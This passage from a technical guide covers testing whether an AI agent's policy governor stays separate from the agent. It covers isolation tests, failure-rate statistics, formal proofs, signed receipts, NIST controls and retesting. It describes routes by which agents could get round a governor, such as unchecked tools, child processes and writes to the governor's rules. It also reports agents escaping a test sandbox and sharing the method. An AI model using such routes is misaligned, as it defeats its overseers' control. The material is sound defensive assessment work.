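| Make the policy store unavailable | Disconnects the store during a run, then restarts the governor without it | The governor refuses actions, or uses the last approved policy for no longer than a stated period |
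| Load the agent's machine | Uses as much processor time, memory and disk as the agent's limits allow, then sends as many proposals as possible | Late answers stay below an agreed share, and none of them lets an unchecked effect through |
| Write to the governor's data | Tries to change, replace and delete policies, logs and keys from the agent's account | Every attempt fails, and the policy's hash stays the same |
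| Add a tool and a child process | Registers a new test tool, then runs a script that starts a second program and exits | The forbidden request never arrives from either, and the governor has a record of each attempt |

The first test includes a frozen process as well as a stopped one because the harness may handle them differently. A stopped process refuses new connections at once, while a frozen one may accept them and never answer. The assessor should also start a long upload before stopping the governor, because some designs check a connection only when it opens and may let the upload continue. The operator should state before the test whether the upload will continue.

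Restarting the governor matters in the policy test because a running governor usually has a copy of the policy in memory. The operator may never have tried starting it without a policy, and some governors, like Microsoft's toolkit, allow everything in that case. The assessor should also try a valid policy file that contains no rules.

The load test has to time each answer, because the average can be within the limit even when many answers are late. In the earlier queue example, the average answer under load took 40 milliseconds, under the 50-millisecond limit, but 29% of answers were late. The assessor should apply the load from the agent's account, since an administrator's account may not have the limits meant to protect the governor. If the governor serves several agents, the assessor should also measure how long the others wait.

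For the write test, the assessor should use both the agent's tools and a shell in its sandbox. On Linux, permission to write to a folder is often enough to replace a file in it, even a read-only one. The agent's account also shouldn't be able to read the keys. The assessor should also have the agent propose a pull request that changes the governor's own rules, which the governor should reject.

The last test is particularly useful for checking claims about generated code. NVIDIA says that OpenShell's kernel-level controls remain in place when an agent runs generated code or starts child processes. An in-process governor might pass with its existing tools but fail this test because nobody has connected the new tool to it. The second program should make its request after the agent has finished, in case the controls end with the agent's session.

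These tests don't show that the policy is good. Microsoft acknowledges that its toolkit judges each tool call separately and can't yet recognize a harmful sequence of permitted calls. An agent might read a confidential file in one permitted call and email its contents in another. The assessor should report this as a weakness in authorization, even if the isolation tests all pass.

#### Who should run the tests

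In October 2026, NIST and the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It advises organizations that train or test highly capable agents to have both people and AI systems attack their controls before deployment, but to use AI systems only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. Such actions are a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test. An ordinary script is enough for the five tests above.

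The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports a dispute over who these should be. Critics argue that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use more established security firms. A company with a few coding agents probably doesn't need either kind of auditor for routine acceptance tests. A colleague who didn't build the system can run them, as long as the team that built it can't overrule the result.

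### What a clean result supports

Suppose that each trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, this gives 0.99%, or about 1%. When n is large, the bound is roughly 3/n, so an assessor would need about 30,000 clean trials to support a bound of one in ten thousand. Even 1% may be too high. An agent that takes 300 actions a day and fails at that rate would fail about three times a day.

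Small tests provide only weak evidence of how reliable a control is. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE, their policy monitor, against an instruction to send top-secret data to an outsider. In each of three configurations, the attack succeeded in all five trials without FORGE and in none of the five with it. This is good evidence that FORGE made a difference, but five trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

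The bound also depends on how the assessor chooses the trials. Sending the same request to a rule-based governor 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300, because a fixed rule gives the same answer each time. The trials should include different kinds of requests in the same proportions as the agent's real work. If they leave out a connector that the agent uses, the result doesn't apply to that connector.

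Tests on a random sample of ordinary requests can miss a route that an adversary would search for. Suppose that one ordinary request in 10,000 takes a route that avoids the governor. A test of 300 random requests would miss this route about 97% of the time, since 0.9999^300 is about 0.97. But an agent that searches for the route and finds it can use it for every harmful action, so the failure rate for those actions can reach 100%. OpenAI's agents also shared their method with one another, so many of them could use a single discovery. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

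The statistical bound is therefore most useful for things that vary from run to run, such as late answers or a language model's verdicts. A single unmediated effect is enough to reject the claim of separation, however many other trials passed. If skilled testers look for an exception and find none, that is stronger evidence than random trials that the separation would hold against an adversary, but it doesn't produce a failure rate either. The strength of this evidence depends on the testers' skill, how long they had and what they knew about the design, so the assessor should record all three.

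An assessor who accepts the claim should state it narrowly. For example, the report might say that under a particular policy and set of images, none of 40 listed routes produced an effect while the governor was down, and that nobody tested the hypervisor for flaws. A later reader can then tell whether the finding still applies.

### What proofs and signed receipts add

A proof can cover every case in a model, including ones that testers would never try. NVIDIA says OpenShell's policy prover uses formal logic to check whether "modeled permissions" stay within boundaries set by the operator. The prover either establishes that they do or identifies a specific action that exceeds those boundaries. It also accounts for the access that connected services add.

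This helps when two reasonable permissions combine badly. Suppose the operator's boundary forbids coding agents from writing to the repository that holds the governor's rules. A developer then adds a connector to the code host, and the connector's standard permissions include writing to every repository in the company. Before anyone approves the change, the prover could identify a write to the governor's repository as an action that exceeds the boundary.

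The proof covers only the permissions in the model. If the model leaves out a shared folder or a second network card, the prover can correctly report that the policy stays within its boundary, even though the agent is sending data out by that route. In its catalog, NIST asks developers to prove that a formal policy model is consistent and sufficient, and separately to show that the specification of the security components matches the model. NIST also warns that not every component can be modeled.

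Palumbo and colleagues make the same condition explicit for FORGE. They prove that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that every relevant action reaches the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts about earlier events. FORGE intercepts actions at selected points in the agent's software, and the proof does not show that those points cover every channel to the outside. An assessor would have to confirm that separately.

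Signed receipts provide evidence about individual decisions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a governor that checks each action against the agent's delegated permissions, rules signed by its owner, and a description of what the action does on the target site, then applies the strictest of the three verdicts. In one example, an advertising agent's permissions allow it to launch a campaign, but the owner's rules require review, so a person has to approve the launch.

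AgentBound then creates a receipt in these steps:

1. It records the action, the three verdicts, the final decision, and identifiers for the exact permissions and rules it used, including a hash of the owner's rules.
2. The agent signs the record.
3. AgentBound signs the record together with the agent's signature, so a later change to either one makes verification fail.
4. An append-only log stores the receipt.

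An auditor can retrieve the same versions of the rules, repeat the decision and check that the result matches. This is much better than a log entry that records only "approved", because settling a dispute doesn't depend on anyone remembering which rules were in force.

An action that bypasses AgentBound gets no receipt, so a complete set of valid receipts doesn't rule out such actions. A receipt also doesn't confirm what happened after the decision, since the tool might have failed or done something different. Kaul and colleagues say the design doesn't cover agents that can change outside systems directly. They also assume that nobody has compromised the signing keys or the governor, and they have not yet published any experimental results.

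As with an ordinary log, comparing receipts with the records of outside services can reveal actions that have no receipt. This works only for services that keep reliable records and accounts that the assessor knows about. Attestation has a similar limit, because it can confirm which governor is running but not that every effect reaches it.

### Mapping the tests to NIST controls

Assessors often have to report their findings against SP 800-53 controls, five of which cover most of the separation between an agent and its governor.

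| Control | What it requires | What to check for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-25, reference monitor | A checker that is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyze and test completely | All the tests above, and whether anyone could realistically review the governor's code |
| SC-2, separation of system and user functionality | User functions kept apart from system management | Whether the agent can reach the interface that administrators use to configure the governor |
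| SC-3, security function isolation | Security functions isolated from other functions | Whether the governor shares a process, an account or writable files with the agent's tools |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Monitored and controlled communication at the system's boundary | Whether the network denies traffic by default and sends the rest through a proxy |
| SC-39, process isolation | A separate execution domain for each process | Whether the agent's processes can read or change the governor's memory |

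Under NIST's explanation of SC-3, any nonsecurity function inside the isolation boundary counts as security-relevant, because errors or malicious code in it can directly affect the security functions. If the governor runs in the same process as the harness, the assessor therefore has to review both.

The five controls don't directly require the governor to have its own compute or a protected log. SC-6 covers compute through priorities or quotas that stop one process from taking resources another needs. AU-9 covers logs, with optional additions such as storing them on a physically separate system and requiring two people to approve a deletion.

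A system can meet a standard NIST baseline without anyone having assessed whether its governor meets the definition of a reference monitor. According to csf.tools' *AC-25*, the reference monitor control is not part of the low, moderate or high baseline, the sets of controls that organizations normally start from. The operator therefore has to add it.

NIST hasn't finished a set of controls for agents. In *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, it plans separate overlays (versions of the SP 800-53 catalog of controls adapted to a particular use) for single agents and for groups of agents. As of late October 2026, only the overlay for predictive AI was available in outline. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence".

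Two other NIST projects are relevant but don't provide a test of separation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) proposes common terms for attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them. This draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until December 18 (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and receive authority. For now, an assessor can combine the existing SP 800-53 controls with the voluntary October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA.

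### When to test again

Retesting only after a deployment isn't enough. Microsoft's Azure team found that an approved tool server can later expand what its tools offer to do, without the operator installing anything.

An operator can detect some of these changes by comparing tool definitions. According to Microsoft's description of its toolkit, an agent's program receives each tool's name, description and parameters when it connects to a server. The operator can store a hash of the approved list, compare it with the hash of the list received at each connection, and block the server if the two differ. For example, if a tool for reading support tickets gains a parameter for sending a reply, the hash will change and a person can review the new version.

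The comparison won't reveal a server that changes what a tool does without changing its definition, so the operator should also limit the credential the server receives. If the ticket server's credential is read-only, the server can't use it to send a reply, however its tools are described.

Most other triggers are changes that the operator makes:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
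| A new tool or connector | It adds a route to an effect that the governor doesn't check | The tool test, and the test with the governor stopped |
| A newly shared credential | The agent gains permissions that somebody intended for another program | The write test, and a review of everything the credential can reach |
| A new image for the agent or governor | It contains old keys, or lacks a setting that the previous image had | All five tests |
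| A restored backup | An old policy, a canceled credential or a lower count comes back | The write test, and a comparison of the policy and counts with current records |
| An upgrade to the governor, harness, kernel or cluster | A default changes, or a feature that enforced a rule stops working | All five tests |
| More agents, or heavier work | The governor no longer answers in time | The load test |
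| A more capable model | The agent finds a path that earlier models missed | Testing by skilled attackers |

A policy change should also trigger a retest, even though it may not look like a deployment. NVIDIA notes that operators can change the policy of a running OpenShell sandbox without restarting the agent. This makes it quick to tighten a rule, but also to loosen one. The operator can compare the policy's current hash with the approved one every few minutes and run the relevant tests whenever it changes.

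Repairs need a retest too. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the rebuilt package service one day after testing resumed. NIST, NSA and CISA list verifying containment before restarting agents among their ten key practices. The assessor should repeat the test that failed and then look for other routes to the same effect, because a repair may close only the route that somebody noticed.

An operator can automate most of these tests and run them in a fresh copy of the system before each release. Between releases, a small program in each sandbox can try once an hour to send a forbidden request to the operator's own test server. If a request arrives, the operator can stop the agents and look for the change that let it through. Before relying on this check, the operator should deliberately allow the request through in a test copy and confirm that the check detects it.
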